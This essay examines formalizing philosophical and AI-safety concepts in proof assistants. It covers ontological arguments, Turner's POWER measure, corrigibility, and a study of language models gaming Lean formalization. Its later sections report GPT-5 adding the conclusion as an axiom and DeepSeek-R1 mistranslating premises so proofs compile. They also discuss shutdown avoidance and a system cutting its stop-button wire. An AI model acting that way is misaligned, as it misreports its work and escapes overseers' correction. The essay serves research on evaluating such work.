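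Turing's 1936 analysis started from a person calculating on paper, who can distinguish only finitely many symbols, be in only finitely many states of mind, and take in only a limited stretch of paper at a time. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich (2008) made the idea more abstract in *A Natural Axiomatization of Computability and Proof of Church's Thesis*. Their postulates require, roughly, that an algorithm proceed in separate steps, that each step depend on a bounded part of its current state, and that it start with nothing beyond basic arithmetic. They prove that every function on the natural numbers computed by such an algorithm is computable by a Turing machine.

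Nobody disputes that this is a theorem, but people disagree about whether the postulates describe what people already meant by "algorithm" or replace a looser notion with a sharper one. Nesterov mentions a thought experiment in which a device falls into a black hole and completes step n of a calculation in 2⁻ⁿ seconds, so it finishes infinitely many steps within a second. Nesterov doubts that anybody thinks this is physically feasible. A person with pencil and paper could never do it, for reasons unrelated to black holes, but whether a machine could do it depends on physics. Someone has to choose between these notions of algorithm before a proof can start, and the proof cannot justify that choice.

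The Church–Turing thesis also matters for the impossibility theorem of Bastounis and colleagues. Their proof applies to Turing machines, and so to AI systems that run on ordinary computers. One has to accept the thesis to conclude that no method a person could follow would do better.

### The paradox of adequate formalization

Dutilh Novaes and Reck see a general difficulty behind such disputes, which they call the paradox of adequate formalization. A formal definition has to stay close to the intended notion, or its results will be about something else, but it also has to differ from that notion if we are to learn anything new from it. In Carnap's terms, similarity and fruitfulness are in tension. A perfect copy of a vague notion would be equally vague, and the more a definition sharpens the notion, the more reason we have to ask whether it still describes the same one.

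They accept the tension and conclude that formalization is inherently paradoxical but worth doing anyway, because it helps people discover things they would otherwise miss. One of their main examples is the statistical prediction rule, a simple formula that combines a few measurements to forecast an outcome. Such rules often predict at least as well as experts, although they look nothing like an expert's reasoning. Their value lies in how well they predict, which we can measure, and making them resemble the expert's thinking more closely might even make them worse.

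This answer suits people devising a new concept better than people translating a textbook, because a textbook's notions are usually exact already. People disagree about central cases of a notion like causality, so a squeeze would fail for lack of premises that everyone accepts. Lean could still prove what follows from each proposed definition, and the people who disagree could compare the consequences.

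## Philosophical concepts in proof assistants

Philosophers and computer scientists have formalized several definitions from metaphysics in proof assistants. Most of their work concerns ontological arguments, which try to prove that God exists from definitions and general principles alone. Anselm of Canterbury gave the first one nearly a thousand years ago, and the logician Kurt Gödel left another in a manuscript dated 1970. Gödel had shown some notes on it to Dana Scott, who presented a slightly changed version in a seminar at Princeton. Scott did so without permission, according to *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025).

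### Gödel's argument in Scott's version

The argument counts a claim as necessary if it is true in every possible world, and as possible if it is true in at least one. One property necessarily implies another if, in every possible world, everything with the first property also has the second. The central term, "positive", has no definition, only axioms. In 2014 Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers*, formalized Scott's version, which has five:

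1. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being God-like is positive.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

Three definitions complete the list:

- A being is God-like if it has every positive property.
- A property is an essence of a thing if the thing has it and it necessarily implies all the thing's properties.
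- A thing has necessary existence if each of its essences applies to something in every possible world.

The proof first shows that every positive property applies to something in some possible world. A property that applied to nothing in any world would necessarily imply every property, including its own negation, because there would be no exceptions. If it were positive, axiom 2 would make its negation positive too, which axiom 1 forbids. Being God-like is positive, so some possible world contains a God-like being. That being has necessary existence, and being God-like is provably one of its essences. A God-like being therefore exists in every possible world, including ours.

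Automated provers confirmed the steps of Gödel's argument. Critics had objected that it relied on S5, a strong logic of necessity, but the provers showed that a weaker logic, KB, is enough. In KB, if one world is possible from the standpoint of another, the second is also possible from the standpoint of the first.

### The missing clause

Gödel's manuscript defines "essence" without requiring that a thing have the property that is its essence. This omission makes the axioms inconsistent, though it looks harmless. Nothing in any world has the property of being different from itself, so that property necessarily implies every property and, under Gödel's wording, is an essence of everything. A thing could then have necessary existence only if something were different from itself, so nothing in any world has necessary existence. But axiom 5 makes necessary existence positive, and every positive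 property applies to something in some world.

The prover Leo-II found this contradiction in 2013. In the published experiments, it took less than eight seconds when given only the axioms and definitions it needed. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that people took much longer to understand the machine's proof. The philosopher Robert Adams had already noticed that an empty property would be an essence of everything, but had not called the axioms inconsistent. Scott had added the missing clause simply because it seemed natural. Nitpick, a program that searches for small structures that satisfy a set of axioms, confirmed that his version is consistent.

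A second repair keeps Gödel's definition of "essence" and changes "necessarily implies" so that an empty property implies nothing. This repair is also consistent, but without a further axiom it allows a structure in which the empty property is positive and nothing is God-like. Researchers can use Isabelle to compare the consequences of the two repairs, but not to determine which one Gödel would have wanted. The best evidence is an earlier version of the argument in Gödel's notebooks, which contains Scott's clause. Benzmüller and Scott consider it an open question whether Gödel later dropped the clause on purpose.

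The manuscript also lacks Scott's axiom 3. Gödel instead assumed that the combination of two positive properties is positive, and added in a footnote that this holds for "any number of summands". *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (Benzmüller, 2026) proves that the argument needs the footnote. The proof uses a structure whose individuals are the natural numbers and in which "greater than n" is positive for every n. The combination of any two positive properties is positive, and the other axioms hold, but no number is greater than all numbers, so nothing is God-like.

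### Modal collapse

Scott's axioms are consistent, but they imply that everything true is necessarily true. If it is raining, then everything, including the God-like being, has the property of being such that it is raining. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so it necessarily implies every property the being has, including this one. Since a God-like being exists in every possible world, it is raining in every possible world.

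Jordan Howard Sobel pointed out this "modal collapse" in 1987, and the provers confirmed it. Many philosophers consider it a serious defect because it rules out chance and free will. Benzmüller and Scott think that Gödel probably welcomed it. A machine can prove that the collapse follows from the axioms, but whether this counts against them depends on what they were meant to capture.

Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each changed the argument to avoid the collapse, and checks in Isabelle confirmed that both changes work. Fitting's version keeps most of Scott's wording but avoids the collapse by restricting positive properties to those that apply to the same individuals in every possible world. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) point out in *Computer Science and Metaphysics* that this departs from the ordinary notion of a positive property. Honesty seems to be a positive property, yet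 an honest person might have been dishonest.

Another dispute concerned the cause of the collapse. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes argued in 2026 that the collapse occurs in any theory in which the positive properties form an ultrafilter generated by God. Roughly, this means that they are complete and consistent as a family and are exactly the properties God has. Benzmüller refuted this with a counterexample that has two possible worlds and one being. In each world, the positive properties are those the being has there. The being is God-like in both worlds, but a coin could land heads in one and tails in the other, so there is no collapse.

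Axiom 4 fails in this example because "being such that the coin lands heads" is positive in only one world. Isabelle also verified that axiom 4 and the collapse are equivalent if the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each world. Odifreddi and Gomes could reply that they meant the same ultrafilter in every world. On that reading, they are right about Gödel's "positive", and the remaining disagreement is about what to include in the idea of an ultrafilter.

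### What "positive" could mean

None of these results shows that "positive" means what Gödel intended. Imagine a single possible world, pick any object in it, say a teapot, and call a property positive if the teapot has it. All five of Scott's axioms hold:

- The teapot has either a given property or its negation, but not both.
- If it has a property, it has everything that property implies.
- It has every positive property, so it is God-like and being God-like is positive.
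- With only one world, whatever is positive is necessarily positive.
- Each of the teapot's essences applies to the teapot, so it has necessary existence.

One possible world is enough. The collapse implies that nothing could be different from how it is, so further worlds would make no difference to the axioms.

Benzmüller and Scott rewrote the axioms for negative properties instead of positive ones, and Isabelle proved that an "Evil-like" being necessarily exists. This being has the same properties as the God-like being because nothing in the axioms was specific to goodness.

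Gödel had a much richer notion in mind. He explained in a comment on the argument that he meant "positive" in a moral and aesthetic sense. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller (2026) trace the background to Leibniz, who conceived of God as absolutely infinite, in *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse*. One could add axioms that exclude teapots, but someone would have to judge whether those axioms are true of positive properties in Gödel's sense. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo likewise leave the critical discussion of concepts and axioms to people.

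### Anselm's argument with one premise

Anselm described God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. In 1991 Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta expressed this as "the conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable" and derived God's existence from three premises. In *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011), they report that the automated prover Prover9 found a proof that needs only one premise: if God does not exist, then something greater than God is conceivable.

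The shorter proof depends on how Oppenheimer and Zalta's logic treats the word "the". A simple claim about "the so-and-so" is false unless exactly one thing fits the description. Suppose God does not exist. By the premise, some conceivable thing is greater than God. For this to be true, exactly one thing must fit the description of God. But by that description, nothing greater than that thing is conceivable, which is a contradiction. So God exists.

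The same reasoning shows that "something greater than God is conceivable" is false whether or not God exists. The premise therefore amounts to "if God does not exist, then a false statement is true", which holds exactly when God exists. Prover9 found a shorter proof, but it is hard to see how that proof could persuade anyone, since anyone who doubts the conclusion has just as much reason to doubt the premise.

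Oppenheimer and Zalta thought that using a single premise would make it clearer whether the argument is sound, and they eventually rejected the new argument themselves. Paweł Garbacz criticized the simplification in a 2012 paper. In 2017, Oppenheimer and Zalta corrected their web page about the Prover9 version, which is now titled *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*.

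In slides in *Computational Metaphysics*, Rushby warns that descriptions like Anselm's are tricky and that one must first check they are well defined. For example, Isabelle's own operator for "the x such that" returns a default value when nothing fits. If nothing fitted Anselm's description, "God" could then stand for a nonexistent object that many conceivable things surpass. The argument's single premise would be true of that object but its conclusion, that God exists, would be false, so the argument would need another premise. The number of premises Anselm's argument needs thus depends partly on a convention for "the" that Anselm never stated.

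### A paradox in object theory

Zalta's object theory is a general account of abstract objects, such as numbers and fictional characters. It distinguishes two ways of having a property, exemplifying it and encoding it. An ordinary detective exemplifies being a detective, whereas Sherlock Holmes only encodes it. In the theory, for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties meeting that condition.

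Without restrictions, this leads to a contradiction. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let a be an abstract object that encodes K and nothing else. If a exemplifies K, it encodes a property that it does not exemplify. That property can only be K, so a does not exemplify K. If a does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property that it does not exemplify, so it does exemplify K.

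Zalta knew of this danger, and earlier versions of the theory banned expressions like the one that defines K. When Daniel Kirchner put the theory into Isabelle, it emerged that the ban did not cover statements about encoding inside a definite description, so the paradox could return through a property defined using "the object that …". *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2017) reported this as a new and important paradox.

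They allowed all such expressions instead of extending the ban, but stopped assuming that each one stands for a property. The theory already handled descriptions that fit nothing, such as "the present king of France", and now treats paradoxical property expressions the same way. The repair also let every formula of the theory, including those about encoding, express a proposition, which was a benefit nobody had been looking for.

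Kirchner's formalization has two levels. The lower level builds a structure inside Isabelle that satisfies the theory, and the upper level allows only the theory's own axioms and rules. Without the upper level, Isabelle might prove facts about the structure that do not follow from the theory. The structure was also a useful source of conjectures. Zalta had proved only that there are at least 6 properties, but the structure contained at least 16, and the researchers then proved from the axioms that there are at least 16.

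The work in Isabelle showed that the old rules allowed a contradiction and helped test the new ones, but it did not show that abstract objects exist or that encoding is the right account of how Holmes is a detective.

### Judging a translation by the whole argument

Gödel and Zalta had already written their theories in something close to a formal language. Most philosophers write ordinary sentences, and someone has to decide what these mean before a prover can help. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, propose a method called computational hermeneutics, after the theory of interpretation. It judges the formal version of a sentence by how well the whole argument comes out under it. In outline, the method works as follows:

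1. Write a candidate formal version of every sentence in the argument.
2. Use automated provers to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises.
3. If it does not, revise a sentence or add a "meaning postulate", Carnap's term for an axiom about how the meanings of words are related.
4. Do the same for the other arguments in the debate, and keep the versions under which the arguments support or attack one another as intended.
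5. Repeat, since a change to one word affects every sentence that contains it.

Suppose one person argues, "Whales nurse their young, so they are not fish", and another replies, "Whales live in water, so they are fish". Neither conclusion follows without a further assumption. The postulate "nothing that nurses its young is a fish" completes the first argument, and "everything that lives in water is a fish" completes the second. If the speakers use "fish" in different senses, both arguments can be valid with true premises, but then the reply is not an objection because it is about something else. Step 4 rules out this reading by requiring a single sense of "fish". At least one argument must then fail, because both start from true premises and their conclusions conflict, but the method does not determine which one.

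One objection is that the method, which draws on Donald Davidson's view that an interpreter should assume speakers are mostly right, rewards charity over accuracy. Some authors reason badly, and one can make any argument valid by adding the postulate "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". The result may be a better argument than the author gave.

If definitions are judged by validity alone, the definition of "essence" in Gödel's manuscript passes, because it makes his axioms inconsistent and anything follows from inconsistent axioms. The method therefore also needs a consistency check, which would lead it to select Scott's definition. Scott's definition may be what Gödel meant, or it may correct a mistake Gödel really made. The earlier notes are better evidence of his intention, because they would count even if the argument failed.

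Fuenmayor and Benzmüller concede that no machine can verify agreement with a concept that is tacit and vague. For example, no prover would reject the God-like teapot, an interpretation of Scott's axioms that nobody intended.

Philosophers have also proposed criteria for formalizing single sentences. Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda give four:

- Reliability: whenever the formal version makes an argument valid, the corresponding argument in ordinary language is correct.
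- Ambitiousness: the formal version accounts for as many as possible of the correct arguments in which the sentence occurs.
- Transparency: the formal version keeps close to the sentence's grammatical structure.
- Parsimony: the formal version uses no more logical vocabulary than it needs.

Reliability and ambitiousness limit excessive charity because they cover many arguments, including some the author never considered. Gödel's definition of "essence" fails on reliability because it implies that being different from oneself is an essence of the Eiffel Tower. Georg Brun also wants similar sentences to receive similar formal versions, which makes it harder to rescue one argument with a special assumption. In his view, people adjust their formal versions and their judgments about particular arguments to each other until the two agree. This requires some firm judgments to start from, and people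 have plenty of those for "prime" and "fish" but far fewer for "positive".

### Language models as assistants

In 2026 researchers began to report philosophical formalizations written with the help of language models. Benzmüller used Anthropic's Claude to prepare the Isabelle files for *Demodalising Gödel's God?*. The files contain 170 statements, of which the kernel checked 125. Another 28 are counterexamples that Nitpick found, 16 are structures it found that show consistency, and one records an unsuccessful limited search. The central counterexample has two worlds and one being. Benzmüller had it written out and proved so that it no longer depends on Nitpick. He reviewed every formal claim himself.

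Another project began in July 2026, when Benzmüller suggested in a talk that AI systems might settle three questions he and Scott had left open. The questions mostly concern whether parts of Gödel's argument work in S4, a logic without KB's requirement that possibility run both ways between worlds. Benzmüller worked with an AI assistant and had proofs for the S4 questions within a day. Benzmüller (2026) explains in *Proofs Without Nominals* that he did not circulate them because he was unsure they were proofs in the right logic.

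The doubt arises because Isabelle has no built-in notion of necessity, so researchers have to define it. They define a proposition as a function that gives a truth value for each possible world, and "necessarily p" as the claim that p is true in every world possible from the current one. In Isabelle, "every property" then includes properties such as "being in world w", which Gödel's modal language cannot express. A proof that uses such a property is valid in Isabelle but may not correspond to any proof in Gödel's logic, and readers cannot tell this from the theorem's statement.

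Benzmüller therefore wrote a program to inspect the proofs. It certified that the proofs of 313 of the 427 facts in the earlier study with Scott stay within the modal language. The other 114 proofs contained terms that a prover had inserted unnecessarily, and each of those facts now has a new proof that passes.

New proofs of the open questions also stayed within the language, but they had a different weakness. Gödel's "any number of summands", taken literally, includes zero, and the proofs relied on a combination of no properties. Benzmüller judged that they settled the questions "too cheaply to convince". He then required at least two different properties and obtained the same answers, although one version of the axioms needed a further change. Isabelle and Lean had both accepted the first answers, and only someone who knew Gödel's argument well could see that they relied on a case he had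 probably not intended.

*Formalizing Formal Semantics* (2026) describes a larger collection, the Formal Atlas, which covers theories of meaning in natural language. GPT-6 Astra and two versions of Claude Fable helped formulate definitions, search for existing ones, and write and repair proofs. The project did not measure how much time this saved, but a single developer would have found it difficult to build the collection without help.

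These projects show that current models are useful to specialists who already know the theories and can recognize a suspicious proof. They provide little evidence of how faithfully a model would formalize an unfamiliar philosophical argument by itself. *Formalizing Formal Semantics* proposes a test that would help measure this by comparing a language model working alone with one that can look up sources and one that can use a proof assistant. The researchers would change the test arguments, sometimes preserving an inference and sometimes reversing it, and would score translation separately from the search for proofs.

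## What the gap means for checking conceptual work by AI

Conceptual work consists of proposing definitions of contested notions and defending them against rivals. AI safety research has several such notions, among them power and corrigibility. Corrigibility is roughly an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. A first attempt in Lean might look like this:

```
def Corrigible (a : Agent) : Prop :=
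  ∀ t : Time, AskedToStop a t → Stops a t
```

Suppose a definition calls a system corrigible if it stops every time someone asks it to. This compiles if the other terms already have definitions. But if "asking" means sending a signal that reaches the system, and the system has cut the wire to its own stop button, no signal ever arrives. The condition then holds vacuously, so the system counts as corrigible, and this can be proved in Lean. To see that the proof exposes a bad definition, you have to know why people wanted the concept, and no textbook contains the right definition for comparison.

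### How checkable conceptual research is

Many researchers hope that AI systems will soon do much of the work of alignment, which means making AI pursue the aims people intend. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work has a number to improve, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes mathematics, people check claims by experiment or with formal methods. When people have to judge conceptual research, they have no such number or check, so they can only think and argue about it. Philosophy and futurism are the main examples. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because experiments and mathematics could test it.

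Carlsmith counts attempts to formalize notions such as agency as conceptual work, even though the definitions they produce are exact. This seems right, because researchers usually disagree about which formula to choose rather than about what follows from it.

Philosophers have a weak record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, but he is still cautiously optimistic. He expects AI systems to automate experimental alignment research first, and then to test ways of evaluating conceptual research. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and see whether AI assistance helps those people spot them. The same experiment would work with flawed definitions. Carlsmith also notes that philosophers often agree on whether an objection is forceful, even when they disagree about the conclusion.

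Others are less hopeful. One reader replied under *Can we safely automate alignment research* that revenue or chip production can ultimately measure progress in AI capabilities, but only "potentially faulty human judgement" can measure progress in alignment. If so, capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that alignment research involves many "fuzzy tasks" that are hard to supervise, so even AI systems that aren't trying to sabotage the work could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments. This could happen if a correct proof rested on a poor definition.

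### A formula for power

Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable AI systems would seek power whatever their goals, or whether people who worry about this are projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to make the question precise. They started from one of several philosophical accounts of power, which defines it as the ability to achieve a range of goals.

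Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves step by step between states and receives a reward in each. A reward function R assigns a number to every state and represents a goal. The measure, written in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly rewards lose value with delay. V\*(s, γ) is the largest total of discounted rewards the agent can collect from s onwards, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

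Suppose that s leads to a single final state x, which the agent never leaves. Then

V\*(s, γ) = R(s) + γR(x) + γ²R(x) + … = R(s) + γ/(1 − γ) · R(x)

Subtracting R(s) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves R(x). If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, R(x) averages 1/2, so s has a POWER of 1/2.

If s leads to three final states, the agent picks the one with the highest reward. All three rewards are below t with probability t³, so the highest exceeds t with probability 1 − t³. Its average is

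∫₀¹ (1 − t³) dt = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4

With n final states, the result is n/(n + 1). More options give more POWER, as the informal idea suggests.

Turner and colleagues also tested their measure, POWER, on examples, much as one tests a definition in Lean. They compared it with an older measure, empowerment, which in a simple world depends on how many states the agent can reach in n steps. In one example, empowerment keeps changing as n alternates between odd and even, whereas POWER converges to a single value as γ approaches 1.

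They also report that the measure counts every lottery player as able to win, because some ticket wins and an optimal agent would choose it. To address this problem, they give a variant in an appendix that replaces the optimal strategy with the best one the agent knows. In an example with five final states and the same uniform rewards, an agent scores 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it can find three of the states, and 5/6 if it can find all five.

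### Three ways to be off

The measure gives a stranger result when there are several ways to shut down. Suppose a robot is at a fork between two corridors. One leads to three parking bays, and the robot permanently switches itself off in whichever it chooses. The other leads to a workbench, where it runs forever. If the model has one state for each bay and one for the workbench, the parking corridor has a POWER of 3/4 and the workbench corridor 1/2. By this measure, the robot has more power if it goes to switch itself off than if it goes to work. Empowerment gives the same ranking, because the robot can reach three states from the parking corridor and only one from the workbench corridor.

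Lean could certify the formula and the arithmetic. The problem is how the model divides the world into states. If all three bays are one state, the corridors tie at 1/2. If there is one "off" state and nine states for nine jobs, the working corridor wins by 9/10 to 1/2, which is closer to what most people would expect. Turner and colleagues treat shutdown as a single state, which is common in models of this kind.

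The measure doesn't determine how finely to divide the states, which weakens the defense that the model is at fault because a running robot can do far more than one thing. Suppose each state also includes a record of every command the robot has issued, even commands that had no effect. If the robot always has two commands and nothing happens by chance, every state has two successors, whether the robot is on or off. In a process that ends after a fixed number of steps, all states with the same number of steps left then have equal POWER. The record removes the difference in POWER between on and off without changing what the robot can do.

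Another remedy is to consider only reward functions that give the three bays the same reward. Having three bays is then no better than having one, and the corridors tie again. This is sensible, because few goals depend on where a robot parks. But it requires a view about which goals are realistic, and the main theorems of Turner and colleagues don't rely on one.

### What the theorems show

Those theorems compare two actions, A and B, across every way of distributing a given reward function's rewards over the states. If everything the agent can do after B has a counterpart after A, then, under some further conditions, at least as many arrangements favor A as favor B. A single shutdown state offers no further options, so for agents that maximize their long-run average reward, most arrangements favor ending up somewhere else. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown.

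The same reasoning favors shutdown at the robot's fork. Four different rewards can be assigned to the three bays and the workbench in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the highest reward is in a bay.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection on a larger scale. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements favor entering it. Accepting this would mean that we could make AI systems safe by teaching them about Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would recognize how alike these states are and value them similarly. But then the number of states no longer matters, so the argument that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state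 also fails.

Thorstad also doubts that counting arrangements shows how likely an agent is to have particular values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most arrangements of his values would favor a crime, but he would hardly be more likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this point by noting that some arrangements may be more probable than others and that designers try to choose good rewards, although they think choosing them may be hard. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

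Turner has since become more critical of the paper. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls its focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment. He also says it mistakenly treats reward as the thing a trained system aims for. Rewards shape a system's behavior during training, but they need not become its goal. He considers a 2022 sequel more applicable to realistic systems. The sequel doesn't assume optimal agents, and it attributes the tendency to seek power to how changing a reward function or another parameter can redirect a system's behavior. Turner still likes the first paper and is proud of it.

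Turner questions whether optimal policies are a good guide to trained systems. Thorstad questions whether POWER is the kind of power that should worry people, since an agent could seek it to benefit humanity. Neither criticism concerns the proofs, so a Lean version of the paper would not settle either question.

### Specifications for guaranteed safety

A poor definition is more dangerous when people rely on it for safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a safety framework with three components: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof people can audit. The proof can establish that an AI system meets the specification, provided that the world behaves like the model.

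Suppose an engineer wants to prevent power-seeking and writes the specification "at every fork, take the path with less POWER". In the robot's world, the verifier could certify a robot that always goes to the workbench and never switches itself off. The proof would be valid, but the engineer wanted a robot that accepts shutdown.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* raises a related concern about the framework. If language models write the formal specification, their translation of the ordinary-language requirement is difficult to check independently. The world model can also leave things out. A proof about a reactor's control software covers only the reactor physics that someone has described, and a fuller description gives reviewers more to check. These problems are much smaller for a narrow requirement, such as a maximum temperature, than for one that depends on a concept like power.

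### Mistakes and improvements

Mathematical definitions are easier to check partly because people already agree on much of what the terms mean. "Prime" has textbook definitions, undisputed examples and a trusted definition in Mathlib. For "power", there are competing accounts, no agreed source text and no tested library of related concepts to build on. People agree that tying someone to a chair reduces that person's power, but the few examples like this leave most of the concept unsettled.

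The contrast isn't absolute. Carlsmith points out that some ideas about deceptive AI systems began as pure theory and later became testable. Researchers could likewise compute POWER in small environments and test whether it predicts what trained agents do.

Explication, in Carnap's sense, also has a different standard of success from translation. An explication may depart from the old concept on purpose, so a difference between the definition and ordinary usage can be a mistake or an improvement.

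The lottery example could be either. In everyday terms, nobody has the power to win the lottery at will. But one could argue that POWER measures what a situation makes possible, regardless of what the agent knows, and that separating the two is useful. Turner and colleagues kept the original measure for their theorems and offered the variant for agents with limited knowledge.

The exact definition also showed that optimal agents don't always tend to seek POWER, though one might think they do almost by definition. Turner and colleagues found an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet with random rewards the second action is optimal twice as often. This would have been hard to notice without an exact measure.

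It is harder to call the parking bays an improvement, because people worry about powerful AI for what it might do to them, and a robot that has switched itself off can do nothing. Three bays arguably let the robot satisfy a wider range of goals, if goals can include where it parks, and that is consistent with the account of power behind the measure. But a measure that ranks this robot above a running one is a poor basis for conclusions about the danger people worry about.

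Someone defending a definition could call any odd result a deliberate departure from ordinary usage. This is less of a problem if the author states beforehand what the definition is for, because others can then ask whether a departure serves that purpose.

### Definitions that make theorems easy

Training that rewards an AI system for proving theorems could favor definitions that make the theorems easy, depending on the theorem. Suppose a system drafts 100 definitions of a notion, 20 of them good, and keeps those from which it can prove a chosen theorem. If the theorem is a known fact about the notion, the system might keep all 20 good definitions and 20 bad ones, which would raise the share of good definitions from 20 to 50 percent. If the theorem is an open conjecture, it might keep perhaps 5 good definitions and 40 bad ones, which would lower the share to 11 percent.

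In mathematics, tests of a definition mostly use known facts. Whether advanced AI would tend to seek power is an open question, so a definition that makes either answer trivial is suspect. Fruitfulness is one of Carnap's criteria, but the number of theorems is weak evidence of it when a machine can produce them easily.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* looked for a related problem in a simpler setting. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 worked on 303 logic problems, each with a few English premises and a conclusion to prove or refute. No library supplied the concepts, so the models had to write every axiom in Lean themselves. The study counts an error as gaming, whatever the model intended, if it lets a proof compile that would have failed with a faithful translation.

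In the main experiments, each model wrote the axioms and the proof together. When free to choose their answers, the models answered "uncertain" for 27 to 43 percent of the problems, and 94 to 98 percent of their definite answers were correct. The researchers then told the models which answer to prove, and in some runs also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. When the models could not prove the requested answer, they mostly reported failure.

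A judge model attributed only 29 of 124 wrong answers with compiled proofs to unfaithful translations. The share was 35 percent in runs with the hint and 16 percent in runs without it. The researchers concluded that there was no systematic gaming when a model wrote everything in one pass.

The results were different when the models had to write the axioms first and then leave them unchanged. GPT-5 broke this rule by adding axioms in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers classified, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once, but it sometimes mistranslated the premises at the start.

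In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to be tested is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs another premise linking Tokyo to those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the given premise correctly but then added the conclusion as an axiom, although its final answer was "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the given premise and the conclusion as the same statement, after noting in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. Comparing the axioms before and after the proof reveals GPT-5's added axiom but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation.

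The study is therefore only partly reassuring. The researchers mainly examined wrong or contradictory answers, plus a sample of correct ones, so they may have missed unfaithful translations that led to correct answers. Both models are now out of date. The models could also admit that they had no proof, and the researchers didn't train them with a reward for proofs. A system that is rewarded only when Lean accepts its proof gains nothing by admitting failure. The problem might be worse for contested notions such as "power", because a system can choose a convenient meaning without clearly mistranslating anything.

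### Dividing the work of checking

For a proposal like POWER, people and machines could divide the work roughly as follows:

| Part of the proposal | What a machine can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Whether it is well formed | Whether the ability to achieve many goals is the relevant kind of power |
| Model of the world | What the agent can reach from each state | Whether three parking bays are one state or three |
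| Range of goals | The averages for a given distribution | Whether real AI systems have goals like these |
| Examples | The result in each case | Whether the result is acceptable |
| Theorems | The proofs | Whether the theorems apply to trained systems |

Machines can also help people make these judgments. A program could search small environments for cases where POWER and empowerment disagree, and a language model could generate arguments for each measure. People would then have specific cases to discuss, although they couldn't prove which measure is better.

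An AI system that proposes a definition should hand over more than code that compiles. To let others judge the definition, it should include:

- Purpose: what the definition is for, in ordinary language, and which uses of the word it leaves out.
- Examples: clear and disputed cases with their results, and an explanation of any departure from ordinary usage.
- Rivals: the main alternatives, each with a case where it gives a different result.
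- Modeling choices: which conclusions change if someone splits or merges states, or assumes different goals.
- Assumptions: every axiom and added premise, with a reason for each.
- History: earlier drafts and why the system changed them.

Checking the modeling choices for POWER would have shown that splitting the "off" state can reverse the ranking. The history matters because, as Carlsmith points out, people can evaluate the process behind a piece of research as well as the result. On many problems in the gaming study, GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not in others. The runs with added axioms averaged 2.06 proof attempts, compared with 1.31 for the rest. An assumption that first appears after a failed proof therefore deserves a closer look.

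Reviewers should write down some difficult cases before they see the definition, as with a spec in mathematics. For `Corrigible`, one case with a cut wire would have been enough.
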